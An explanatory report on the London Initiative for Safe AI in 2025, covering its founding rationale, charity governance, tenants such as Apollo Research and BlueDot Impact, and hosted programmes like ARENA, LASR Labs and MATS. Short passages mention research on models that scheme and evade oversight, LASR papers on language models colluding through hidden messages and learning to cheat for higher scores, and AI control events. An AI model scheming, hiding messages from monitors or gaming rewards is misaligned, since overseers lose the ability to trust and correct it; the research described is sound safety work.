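# The London Initiative for Safe AI in 2025: residents, programmes and funding

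## What is the London Initiative for Safe AI, and who ran it in 2025?

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office near Old Street in London for people who work on AI safety. The office opened in September 2023. Researchers and small organisations work there all year, and training programmes use the space for fixed periods. In an early 2025 job advertisement, LISA called the office its "primary project". Residents at the time included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

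Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, defines AI safety broadly as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI, and notes continuing disagreement about what those risks are and how likely they are. LISA's founders had advanced AI systems in mind, and the charity's documents emphasise large-scale and catastrophic risks. Much of the work is technical research into why advanced models behave as they do, and how people can control them or make them behave as intended. The office also hosts research on policy and regulation.

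### Why the founders chose London

Fox, Brozowski and colleagues made the case for the office in a 2024 announcement on two online forums. The LISA team then consisted of Ryan Kidd, Christian Smith, James Fox, Mike Brozowski, Nina Wolff-Ingham and Joe Murray.

Their first argument was that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had offices. The city also had many researchers and software engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but would not or could not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture.

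London was also close to government, and the founders said policymakers and researchers were within 30 minutes of one another. The UK had hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025). The founders also considered British immigration rules more favourable to researchers than American ones. This mattered to MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors and was already sending regular cohorts to London. Despite these advantages, the founders said, hardly anyone had invested in shared facilities, and no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals.

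Most of these points are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial. The argument depends most on the claim about unused talent, but Fox and colleagues did not estimate how many such people there were.

### The theory of change

LISA's theory of change, its account of how its activities should lead to the result it wants, starts from the lack of settled methods in AI safety. Fox and colleagues therefore wanted many lines of research to go ahead at once, including some that nobody had yet thought of. Companies, universities and governments were pursuing only part of this work, so the field needed more researchers and more small organisations.

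Training programmes and doctoral courses were already turning out capable people, but existing organisations had few jobs, and even strong graduates of MATS struggled to find one. Those who carried on alone had no colleagues to challenge their ideas or keep them motivated, which the founders believed made them less productive.

People starting an organisation faced other obstacles. They had to find co-founders without a large network, and they couldn't receive grants until they had set up a legal entity. Small, unknown groups also found it hard to attract speakers or get their events noticed. Renting an ordinary office did little to help. Tenants might worry about the security of discussing certain research there, and nobody at the next desk could fix a software problem or spend ten minutes looking for flaws in a new idea.

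LISA's founders meant the office for researchers at this stage, between training and established work. Residents got a desk they could use at any hour, meals, meeting rooms, and help with immigration and accommodation, and they shared the building with many people working on related problems. Long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances, while a limited number of short-term visitors paid nothing. The aim was for researchers to do better work with this support, and then to move into senior positions or see their organisations grow.

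If the main problem is a shortage of jobs, a desk solves only part of it, because a researcher without an employer still needs an income. The founders' plans included two remedies for this, research fellowships paid for by LISA and fiscal sponsorship, in which an established body holds and administers grants for a group that has no legal entity of its own. Whether LISA went on to provide them matters a good deal to the theory.

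Fox and colleagues anticipated the objection that residents might achieve little, and replied that they would support a wide range of research and expected some of it to fail. They also accepted that companies might hire away the best people, and counted this as a success. In the copy of the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the AI Safety Institute and several universities had already hired LISA residents. They did not say how many, and there is no way to tell which of those residents would have found the same jobs without LISA.

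Another objection was that the government's new institute made LISA redundant. The founders answered that the institute evaluated the most advanced models, whereas LISA would host fundamental research. The division was never strict, since Apollo Research, one of LISA's first residents, also evaluates models. The founders described Apollo as a partner of the institute.

A reader of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the more practical objection that the plan had no dates and did not specify who would do what. The reader also objected that the plan had many stages, each of which could cause delay while the technology was moving fast. The founders' published reply to comments covered the office's location and visitors but did not address these objections.

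### What LISA promised, and what it delivered

The announcement contained five aims for the following two years, a period that ended in 2026. LISA would:

- become a leading research centre that had housed significant work;
- help its member organisations to mature;
- improve the careers of former residents;
- advance a variety of research agendas, including new ones;
- bring new people and organisations into the field.

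None of the five included a number, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. The more concrete promises are easier to follow up, and can be partly checked against LISA's November 2024 advertisement for a front-of-house coordinator, a fuller copy of its early 2025 advertisement for a chief executive, and its undated strategy summary, which lists activities at the office.

| Promise in the announcement | Evidence by the end of 2025 |
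|---|---|
| Move to a larger office | LISA was working from Old Street by November 2024. |
| Host established training programmes | LISA named six in early 2025, among them MATS and the engineering course ARENA. |
| Hold talks, workshops and other events | LISA reported hackathons, seminars, workshops and discussion groups. |
| Evaluate residents' impact routinely | Unconfirmed. In early 2025 LISA made impact analyses part of the chief executive's job. |
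| Award annual LISA Research Fellowships | Unconfirmed. |
| Offer fiscal sponsorship and act as legal employer for other groups' staff | Unconfirmed. The founders had called both services "upcoming". |

The proposal for the fellowships was fairly detailed. Each year LISA would support people who had already shown that they could do high-impact research, for example at MATS or during a doctorate. Fellows would meet LISA's research director biweekly and report on their progress every three months. However, the chief executive advertisement, which describes LISA's work at some length, does not mention a LISA fellowship or fiscal sponsorship.

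*SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, the Charity Commission's entry for LISA, offers a second hint. It says that the charity provides buildings, services and advice, and sponsors or undertakes research, but it does not list grant-making. This is weak evidence, because a fellowship could count as sponsoring research and a job advertisement need not cover every service. Still, no source confirms that LISA awarded a fellowship or sponsored a group by the end of 2025. If it did neither, the office gave researchers company and practical help but did not address the shortage of paid positions.

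### From company to charity

LISA's legal form changed considerably in its first 18 months. The company behind it was formed on 19 June 2023 and changed its name on 24 October that year, a month after the office opened. It is limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, and has no shareholders to receive a profit. Its legal name is Safe AI London Ltd., and LISA is its working name.

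On 25 July 2024 the company adopted new articles of association (its governing rules), and three founders, Christian Smith, James Fox and Michal Brzozowski (Mike Brozowski in LISA's posts), resigned as directors. The date comes from Endole's company data page, *Safe Ai London Ltd*. No source gives a reason for the resignations, but they were probably in preparation for charitable status. The directors of a charitable company are also its trustees, and English charity law restricts payments to trustees. Fox and Brozowski stayed on as senior staff, so their resignations separated the people who ran LISA from those who supervised them.

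The Charity Commission for England and Wales registered LISA as a charity on 14 January 2025. Since then, LISA has had two legal purposes. One is to advance education in AI safety for the public benefit, which includes research, publishing useful results and contributing to public debate. The other is to protect public safety and health by contributing to the safe development, use, governance and regulation of AI.

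LISA changed how it described itself at about the same time. In its November 2024 advertisement, it described a hub led by its members and wrote of reducing the risk of global catastrophe from advanced AI. Its advertisement for a chief executive a few months later closely followed the wording of the charitable purposes. The practical change was that the trustees now had to use LISA's money and premises for those public purposes, even where its members might have preferred something else.

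### The trustees and their other roles

The register listed five trustees in September 2025. The chair was Charles Ciumei KC, a barrister at Essex Court Chambers. According to his MBL Seminars speaker profile, *Charles Ciumei KC*, he specialises in technology disputes, data protection and employment law, and was studying for a master's degree in AI. The others were Ryan Kidd, Adam Gleave, David Norman and Andrew Sutton. Gleave belonged to FAR AI, a US AI safety organisation with which LISA's founders had said they wanted closer ties. The register does not give occupations for Norman or Sutton, and their other posts in 2025 are unclear. A later copy of the list, in the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, has the same five and Connor Campbell, who joined in March 2026.

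MATS lists Kidd on its staff page as its chief executive, president and co-founder, and as a co-founder and board member of LISA. MATS used LISA's office for its extension, the later months of the fellowship. Kidd therefore helped to govern a charity that provided space to an organisation he led.

This could create a conflict whenever the board discussed space or prices. LISA had a limited number of desks and charged its long-term residents different rates. MATS would gain from a low rate and plenty of room, while LISA might do better to charge MATS more or give the desks to someone else. A trustee must decide such questions in the charity's interest alone, and the usual safeguard is to declare the conflict and stay out of the decision. The register does not show how LISA's board dealt with this, and no source suggests that Kidd acted improperly.

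MATS also lists Kidd as an adviser to Pivotal Research and Catalyze Impact, two more of the programmes that LISA hosted in early 2025. The listing shows his roles in late 2026, so he may have taken these up after LISA hosted the programmes. Christian Smith, one of the directors who resigned in 2024, co-founded both LISA and MATS and is now chief operating officer of MATS. Fox, LISA's research director, posted announcements and impact reports on LessWrong for ARENA, which also used the office.

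Admissions would work in a similar way in the founders' original plan. An advisory board drawn from the resident organisations would help LISA judge applicants, and LISA would seek references from MATS mentors. In a small field, the people best able to judge a researcher are often those who have worked with them, but this arrangement also meant that established tenants could influence which newcomers got a desk. A chair from outside the field gave some protection against this at board level.

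### The search for a chief executive

Within weeks of becoming a charity, LISA was looking for its first chief executive. The search was under way in February 2025.

LISA offered a salary of £95,000 to £125,000, and possibly more for an exceptional candidate. The first deadline was 24 February, but a copy of the advertisement on LISA's own pages has a later deadline of 28 February. The successful candidate would lead five full-time staff, the same number of employees as in the company's accounts to June 2024.

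A comment under the advertisement on LessWrong said that LISA had never had a chief executive and that its leadership team was Brozowski, the operations director, and Fox, the research director. Another reader asked why it wanted a chief executive now. The reason may have been that the listed duties went well beyond running an office. The new chief executive would raise money from a wider group of donors, develop other sources of revenue, coordinate admissions and report to the trustees. The new board would also have had one person to hold responsible for the charity's direction.

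No source confirms that LISA filled the post. Brozowski and Fox were in charge at the start of 2025, but it is unclear who led the staff for the rest of the year.

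## Who worked at LISA, and how was it connected to the UK AI Security Institute?

Some people worked at the LISA office every day, some came in once or twice a week, and others came only for a talk or a weekend event. LISA originally offered four types of membership. The table combines the benefits that Fox and colleagues described in 2024 with those in LISA's *Membership overview*, a later guide for applicants.

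| Membership | Who it suited | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | Researchers who wanted to attend events | Talks by well-known researchers, workshops and other events |
| Visiting | People who mainly worked elsewhere | Communal spaces, LISA's online chat group and the option to reserve a desk |
| Resident | Individuals who used LISA as their regular workplace | A desk at any hour, meals, meeting rooms and practical support |
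| Organisation | Groups with their own staff | Fixed or shared desks with resident privileges, a private office if one was free, and the right to run events and programmes |

By the end of 2025 the guide covered only visiting and organisation membership. If the guide was complete, independent researchers could no longer apply for a permanent desk and could only visit occasionally or join through an organisation or programme. This would be a change of direction, because the founders had planned the office partly for people without an employer. The guide gives no reason for it, and LISA may have kept its existing individual residents.

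### How LISA chose its members

LISA said in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, that its research director, operations director and the advisory board of tenants' leaders decided on applications. They looked for agreement with LISA's mission, competence in research and "cultural fit". Most residents would need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, which could come from a MATS mentor, a doctoral supervisor or an employer. LISA also wanted evidence of humility and curiosity.

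Cultural fit and humility are matters of judgement and harder to check than a research record, and people from outside the field's usual networks probably had more trouble demonstrating them. Members had little formal security, because LISA could withdraw membership at its complete discretion, even from a single employee of a member organisation.

This process dates from around 2024. In early 2025, LISA was looking for a chief executive who would coordinate admissions, and it is unclear how much say the advisory board kept.

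### What residents got from the office

Desks were private or open-plan and came with monitors. Residents could also use phone booths, receive visitors and join regular social events. Many shared offices provide most of this, so the case for working at LISA depends heavily on who else works there.

Five tenants and programmes described the benefits of being at LISA in its *Testimonials Member Organisations*. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote that Apollo had had useful conversations over meals and several research collaborations with the talented people there. LISA's staff also saved Apollo time by organising food and equipment. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, another early resident, met Leap's first full-time research employee in the office. Will Saunter of BlueDot Impact recalled finding extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the UK government.

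These examples are specific and quite believable, but LISA published them while it was seeking funding, and four of the five writers sat on its advisory board. They are also more useful as evidence about LISA's first months than about 2025, because the testimonial from ARENA, the engineering course, describes a course in January and February 2024 as upcoming.

Some praise came from people with less of a stake. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind commended a paper by two MATS fellows who had worked from the office under Nanda's supervision. Nanda was glad that LISA had hosted them, but did not suggest that their work would have been worse elsewhere.

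### Apollo Research

Apollo Research often tests AI models before a company releases them. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and can evade human oversight.

In autumn 2025 Apollo was recruiting for its evaluations team, which then had 11 members and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the job advertisement, Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), staff would mainly build tests for deception and sabotage, run experiments to find out why models scheme, and design ways to monitor models already in use.

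The advertisement also describes Apollo's workplace as an office in a building shared with LISA, which suggests that Apollo had its own space by then, although it could still have been an organisation member. Apollo Research's March 2026 advertisement, *Senior Security Engineer*, has the same wording, so Apollo very probably stayed in the building throughout 2025 and into the following spring.

Apollo Research's later location is less certain. In another 2026 advertisement, Apollo said it had about 35 people in London and was opening an office in San Francisco. Its careers page, *We're hiring*, places most staff in those two cities and does not mention LISA.

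### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that teaches technical AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity. In 2025 it said it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022, and that around 1,000 of them worked in "high-impact jobs". It did not say how many would have found such work without a course.

In September 2025 BlueDot Impact, a LISA tenant, had four full-time staff, all in London. They used LISA as their regular workplace and often organised events there. BlueDot was not a fellowship hosted by LISA, and its training figures do not measure what LISA achieved.

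BlueDot stayed through 2025, but by June 2026 it was inviting people to a farewell event at the office. According to the invitation, BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party*, most of the staff were moving to San Francisco to open an office. They had worked from LISA for three years, first in Moorgate, then in Whitechapel and finally in Shoreditch, the area around Old Street. BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* puts the team at seven before the move, with plans to reach 20.

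LISA could reasonably count this as a success, since one of its aims was to help member organisations mature. However, BlueDot had raised $25 million from Open Philanthropy in July 2025, and with that much new money it would probably have grown wherever it was based.

### Individual researchers and the size of the office

LISA said in its early 2025 advertisement for a chief executive that the office housed individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. An older LISA list of affiliations includes the universities of Oxford, Cambridge and Edinburgh, Imperial College London, and companies such as Anthropic and Conjecture. Some other researchers had no employer and lived on grants.

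The figure of 50 counts institutions, so the number of people may have been considerably higher. It also does not separate people who came daily from those who came occasionally. In a reply to comments on their announcement, Fox and colleagues said they expected many applications from occasional visitors, including researchers visiting from the US or Europe and British experts who wanted a desk once or twice a week.

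These sources do not establish whether the number of residents grew in 2025. BlueDot's account of three locations shows that LISA moved twice, and the founders had said that they wanted more space. The funding proposal describes an office with capacity for 120 researchers, but this was a plan, and a larger office would not necessarily have more residents. LISA's membership guides and its advertisement for a chief executive give no count of desks, members or floor space.

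Growth is plausible, but the lists of affiliations cannot show it either. LISA named ten institutions in the older list and said there were others, so that list cannot serve as a baseline for the later figure of more than 50.

### Talks, hackathons and other events

The best-documented 2025 event with BlueDot Impact was the *def/acc hackathon*, which it ran with the research group Apart Research from 21 to 23 November. The organisers invited people to build technology that defends society against threats from AI. Suggested projects included AI models that monitor less trusted models, early warning systems for pandemics, and tools that look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. The organisers provided meals, mentors and $400 in credits for using AI models. They advertised more than 70 participants, but this was the expected number, not a record of attendance.

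Three other events can't be firmly dated to 2025. LISA's online calendar includes a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, with more than 120 guests listed, and a talk by Tyler Tracy on automating research into AI control. AI control covers methods for limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its users. BlueDot Impact also held an evening at LISA called the *AI Safety Content Sprint*, where researchers and video makers wrote scripts together.

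Several later events were for people new to the field. In May 2026 LISA and BlueDot were taking registrations for BlueDot Impact's *Hackathon*, a non-technical day for people who wanted to move into AI safety and felt that everyone else was ahead of them. BlueDot Impact's *AI Risk Content Hackathon* was for making short videos for the public, and Somo's listing of the same name dates it to 6 June. LISA's *How can I make AI go well?*, an undated evening event, gave priority to professionals who did not yet work in AI safety.

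### How LISA differed from Arcadia Impact's office

Arcadia Impact, another London organisation, ran an office used mostly by individuals who worked independently or were the only person there from their organisation, whereas LISA gave much of its space to organisations and training programmes. Arcadia's office also covered subjects other than AI safety. Its AI safety events were mainly for students and young professionals new to the arguments, while LISA concentrated on people already doing relevant work.

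For someone choosing between LISA and Arcadia, experience mattered more than location. A student curious about AI safety would usually have fitted in better at Arcadia's events, and a research team that needed desks would have gone to LISA. A small number of people signed up to both offices. LISA's newer events for career changers made the two more alike, although attending an open evening is very different from having a desk there.

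LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd., but it had no official connection to Safe AI London, a community group run by Arcadia. The group did use LISA's office for at least two hackathons, one on starting AI safety companies (Safe AI London's *Hackathon*) and one on demonstrating what AI systems can do and what risks they pose (Safe AI London).

### Separate from the AI Security Institute

LISA is a charity, separate from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff testing a chatbot in a government building on Parliament Square, a few miles from LISA's office.

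According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), AISI's name change, which the government announced on 14 February 2025, came with a stronger focus on security, including national security risks. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was more critical. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interprets AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

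AISI's work continued to overlap with the research done at LISA after the institute changed its name. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) values at £15 million. Alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is a common research subject among LISA's members.

This weakens the founders' answer to the charge that LISA was redundant. They had said that AISI evaluated models, while LISA would host fundamental research. That was a fair account of AISI's early priorities, which the UK government described largely as evaluations of AI's effects on society, of systems that act on their own and of the safeguards built into models. But the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had promised from the start that AISI would also do fundamental research, and the Alignment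 Project put substantial money into such research.

LISA gives people outside government somewhere to work, while AISI employs researchers and supports projects. Someone funded by the Alignment Project would still need a desk and might well want colleagues nearby. More government spending on AI safety could therefore increase demand for LISA's office, as long as AISI did not hire the people who would have used it.

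### Documented links between LISA and AISI

AISI hired some of them, as LISA's founders reported in 2024. Apollo, a LISA tenant, had a partnership with AISI, but this did not make LISA a partner.

LISA had at least one direct link to AISI in 2025. Apart Research held its *AI Control Hackathon 2025 at LISA* at LISA's office, in collaboration with AISI and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

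Other connections are looser. BlueDot Impact lists AISI as an employer of its graduates, but those graduates may never have visited LISA. BlueDot's testimonial mentions a civil servant who regularly worked from the LISA office, but does not name the person's department. It is unconfirmed whether AISI staff mentored the MATS fellows who worked at LISA.

Fox and colleagues wrote in 2024 about strengthening LISA's partnerships, including with AISI, which implies they thought a relationship already existed. No source shows a formal agreement or any payment between LISA and AISI. The known links are consistent with informal cooperation in a small field, where people change employers and meet at the same events.

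## Which training programmes did LISA host in 2025, and what did they achieve?

LISA hosted six training programmes in 2025, several more than once, but did not run any of them. Each programme chose its own participants, found its own teachers or mentors and raised its own money. LASR Labs, for example, had a separate grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. LISA offered the programmes much the same desks, talks and staff support as its residents, as well as a weekly breakfast club.

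This makes it hard to say how much credit LISA deserves for the results. The people who teach a course are mainly responsible for its quality, and LISA contributed whatever participants gained from being there instead of in another office.

### The programmes and their dates

ARENA, the engineering course, published a report after each of its 2025 runs. Most of the dates for the other programmes come from advertisements by Pivotal, LASR Labs and MATS, so they are planned dates. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, invited applications for a 13-week programme at LISA, probably the cohort that LASR later called spring 2025.

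| Programme | Dates | Length | Participants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, first 2025 cohort | 3 February to 4 April | 9 weeks | Unknown | Mentored research on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity |
| LASR Labs, spring | Unknown | 13 weeks | Unknown | Research papers written in small teams |
| MATS extension, winter fellows | 14 April to 2 August | About 4 months | Unknown | More time for research begun in the main fellowship |
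| ARENA 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May | 4 to 5 weeks | 28 | Machine learning engineering for AI safety |
| Pivotal, second 2025 cohort | 30 June to 29 August | 9 weeks | Unknown | As in the first cohort |
| LASR Labs, summer | 28 July to 24 October | 13 weeks | Unknown, in teams of 3 or 4 | As in spring |
| ARENA 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October | 4 to 5 weeks | 27 | As in 5.0 |
| MATS extension, summer fellows | From about September | 6 to 12 months | Unknown | As for the winter fellows |
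| PIBBSS fellowship | At LISA in early 2025, exact dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI safety research by people from other disciplines |
| Catalyze Impact incubator | At LISA in early 2025, exact dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Help for people founding AI safety organisations |

The programmes overlapped for much of the year. In September, ARENA's participants shared the office with LASR's teams, and one participant told ARENA that the most valuable part of the course was meeting people from MATS, LASR and other groups based there.

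### What ARENA taught

ARENA is for people who can already program well and want to work on technical AI safety. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA received about 350 applications for its 5.0 programme and accepted 33 people, five of whom could not come. It looked for technical ability and signs that applicants would go into AI safety rather than general AI development. It paid for travel, accommodation and meals but did not pay a stipend.

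Few of those accepted were beginners. Eleven of the 28 participants in 5.0 had or were working towards a doctorate in a technical field, and eight were already alignment researchers.

Both 2025 courses had the same five-week timetable:

- **Fundamentals.** Participants built and trained simple neural networks in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. People who already knew this material could skip the week.
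- **Transformers and interpretability.** They built their own transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and then studied which of its internal parts carry out a particular task.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This is training by reward. Participants wrote standard algorithms for it and then used human feedback to adjust a language model, which ARENA described as the dominant alignment method.
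- **Evaluations.** They decided which dangerous behaviour to test for, used a language model to generate test questions, and built AI agents, which act over several steps, with AISI's Inspect software.
- **Capstone project.** Participants spent the last week on a small research project of their own. They also heard careers talks from people at Apollo Research and AISI, and could speak privately to former participants.

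For most of the course, participants worked through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help. By ARENA 6.0, an algorithm matched partners based on a short form that everyone filled in each day.

### ARENA's results

ARENA judges each course by whether it attracted strong participants, improved their skills, brought them into the AI safety community and sped up their move into the field. Most of its evidence comes from surveys before the course and on the last day, in which participants rated themselves and the course out of ten. The next course, 7.0, ran at LISA in January and February 2026 with almost the same structure.

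| Measure | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 |
| Overall enjoyment | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Interpretability skills, before and after | 3.4, 6.1 | 3.7, 6.1 | 3.7, 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning skills, before and after | 3.2, 6.4 | 3.2, 5.8 | 4.0, 7.0 |
| Evaluation skills, before and after | 3.9, 7.5 | 4.2, 7.0 | 4.5, 7.9 |
| Value of being at LISA | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
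| Estimated time to learn the material alone | 9.3 weeks | 10.8 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
| Confirmed full-time positions in AI safety at the end | 8 | 4 | None reported |

Participants liked the course, felt much more capable afterwards and thought they had learned the material in roughly half the time it would have taken them alone. The teaching score fell from 9.3 in ARENA 5.0 to 8.7 in ARENA 6.0, although the staff were largely the same. ARENA thought that different preferences for teaching styles might explain the drop. Such differences are hard to interpret, because each course had fewer than 30 people and a few unusually happy or unhappy participants can noticeably change the average.

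When ARENA asked participants in 6.0 to name their most valuable gain, 14 of the 26 who answered mentioned personal connections in AI safety and 11 mentioned machine learning skills. In 5.0, more participants mentioned machine learning skills than connections. Since people attend partly to meet others in the field, ARENA has good reason to run the course at LISA, where many of them work.

Most participants left ARENA still looking for work, or not yet looking. Eight had positions after 5.0, but ARENA explained that most of them already had their offers when the course began. They came because the skills would help them in jobs or doctorates they were about to start or continue. Another 13 participants were applying for work in the field, and six planned to. After 6.0, four people had confirmed positions, and at least two more were in hiring processes they had started because of the course.

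### What the ratings leave unknown

Self-ratings measure confidence as well as skill, and one can change without the other. Some ARENA 6.0 participants told ARENA they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they had not known how much there was to learn. If so, the before-and-after scores understate their progress. ARENA tested this in 7.0 by asking participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right, so there is no simple way to correct the scores.

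There are also reasons to think the scores are too high. The organisers ran the second survey themselves, on the last day of a free course that most participants had enjoyed. None of ARENA's reports includes an end-of-course skills test, though the organisers already give applicants a coding test and could give a similar one again.

A large rise in confidence does not always mean that the course made much difference. In ARENA 5.0, participants' confidence in designing evaluations rose from 4.2 to 9.0, one of the biggest improvements ARENA reported, but they thought they could have learned that week's material on their own in 1.3 weeks. They rated their progress in interpretability lower, but estimated that it would have taken them 3.1 weeks without the course, which suggests that the interpretability week saved them more time.

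The bigger gap is the lack of a comparison group. ARENA chose fewer than one in ten applicants for 5.0, based on their ability and interest in AI safety, and many of those chosen would probably have made progress anyway. A fairer test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place, by checking how many in each group were working in the field a year later, but ARENA has not published such a comparison. The score for being at LISA has the same problem, since nobody took the course both there and elsewhere.

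### Did people get jobs because employers shared the building?

A reader of the report on ARENA 4.0, which ran in 2024, asked how four people had found AI safety jobs within about four weeks. That seemed very fast for a full hiring process, and the reader wondered whether the employers were also based at LISA.

According to the later reports, most of the successful participants in ARENA 5.0 had their offers before they arrived, as did all six people with confirmed positions after ARENA 8.0, which ran at LISA in May and June 2026. This makes the speed of the placements less surprising, but it also means those offers can't be attributed to the course or to LISA.

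A few cases suggest that being at LISA helped participants get considered for jobs. One participant in 7.0 told ARENA that a hiring process had come about directly from taking the course at LISA, and ARENA reported two such cases in 8.0. Its reports do not name the employers, so it is unclear whether any were LISA tenants. Tenants did have chances to meet participants, as when Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn gave talks on evaluations and on careers during both 2025 courses.

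If tenants hired people they had met over lunch, LISA was doing what its founders intended. Groups that teach ARENA's material elsewhere would then be at a disadvantage, because they could copy the exercises but would not have LISA's tenants nearby. Three known cases in two courses are too few to be sure, and these people were in hiring processes and may not have got the jobs.

### Should ARENA teach less and leave more time for research?

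ARENA's exercises are free online, and people find research harder to do alone, so it is reasonable to ask whether the five weeks in London should be spent mostly on research. A finished project might also impress an employer more than a completed course. Some participants wanted more project work. Eight of the 27 people in 6.0 thought the course was too short, and ARENA found that they mainly wanted two weeks on interpretability or more time for their capstone projects. Participants in 7.0 and 8.0 also asked for longer projects.

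There is a case for keeping the teaching, because free exercises are of little use to people who never finish them. One participant in ARENA 8.0 told ARENA that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. Only a minority preferred the projects to the rest of the course (eight of 28 people in 5.0, five of 27 in 6.0 and four of 29 in 7.0). People who want to spend months on research can apply to LASR or MATS afterwards, and ARENA lists both among the places its graduates have gone.

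ARENA kept the five-week format after 6.0. It added a lot of new teaching material in 2026 and ran a hackathon during 8.0, so participants had two chances to do a project. A shorter evaluations week and a longer capstone would be a sensible compromise to try, since participants repeatedly said evaluations were the easiest part to learn alone.

Four of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 found the office so congested that it affected their concentration, and some mentioned talks taking place right next to the main working area. ARENA attributed the congestion to a considerable growth in the office's popularity.

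### How a LASR team writes a paper

LASR Labs is a 13-week programme in which people who already have the technical skills produce research. It focuses on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. In summer 2025, it offered each participant food, office space, travel and £11,000 for living expenses.

Participants arrived without a project and spent the first week reading and criticising a handful of proposals, with LASR's help, to learn how to judge which research is worth doing. At the end of the week they said which projects they preferred, and LASR put them into teams of three or four. Each team had 12 weeks to run its experiments with an experienced supervisor, write an academic-style paper, and either submit it to a conference or workshop or release it as a preprint. LASR also provided workshops on writing and engineering, career coaching and help keeping to schedule.

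LASR's application notices do not name its 2025 papers, but its papers from summer 2024 show the kind of work it does. *Hidden in Plain Text* is about how language models can collude by hiding messages in ordinary writing, and how to prevent this. *Honesty to Subterfuge* is about how a model that starts out honest can learn to cheat for a higher score.

LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort. LASR Labs counted three papers in the main NeurIPS programme that year, including one chosen for a talk, and a best paper award at a workshop at ICML, another leading conference. In 2024, all five of its papers got into NeurIPS workshops, which are usually easier to enter than the main conference. The summer 2025 teams started too late for that year's NeurIPS, which usually takes submissions in May.

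Conference acceptance is better evidence than a participant's own rating, because the reviewers have no connection with the programme. But they judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, and a paper can be both without making AI safer. The supervisors, who have come from Google DeepMind, AISI and leading universities, presumably deserve some of the credit too.

### MATS and its London extension

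MATS held its main summer 2025 programme in Berkeley, California, from 16 June to 22 August, with 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. LISA's part was the later extension, which was in London by default and open to applications from fellows who wanted to continue their research. ARENA and LASR Labs both reported that the MATS extension was at LISA in early 2025.

MATS advertised a four-month extension to its winter 2024–25 fellows, who generally had to find outside funding to take part. By the summer programme, it was advertising six to 12 months and choosing people largely on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their research plan. MATS describes the longer extension as funded and says that it accepted about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts. The change meant that a fellow could stay at LISA for up to a year, much like a resident.

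The number of fellows based at LISA in 2025 is unknown. The last published breakdown is for the spring 2024 extension, when 45% of the 36 fellows, or about 16 people, were based there. Another 45% worked remotely and 11% used an office in Berkeley. MATS found that 58% of the London fellows worked at LISA regularly, 25% came less often and 17% came rarely or never.

The 45% may not apply to later years. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026) refers to recent extension cohorts of 70 to 80 people, working remotely or from offices in London and Berkeley, but does not specify whether the London office was LISA. The number at LISA may well have grown with the cohorts, but a new office would have reduced it.

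MATS reported that about 75% of its 2024 group published their research in some form, such as a paper, blog post or code. Its career figures cover only 18 people. Five months after the extension, 61% of them were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some work on it, and the remaining 17% (three people) had no job. MATS called their unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme.

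Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS could not find a clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. A third were doing independent research. These results fit the founders' belief that AI safety had more trained people than jobs, and suggest that a longer extension partly postpones the problem.

### Pivotal, PIBBSS and Catalyze Impact

Pivotal gave early-career researchers nine weeks with a mentor and covered more policy than ARENA or LASR. The subjects for its summer cohort were technical AI safety, AI governance and policy, technical methods for governing AI, and the risks where AI meets biology. Pivotal had previously picked fellows and then looked for mentors, but for this cohort candidates applied directly to the mentors they wanted, so that projects would be better defined from the start.

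Later in 2025, Pivotal reported that 70% of the fellows who applied to extend their projects had received funding for up to six months. The figure covers its latest cohort at the time, probably the summer one, and Pivotal did not say how many fellows applied.

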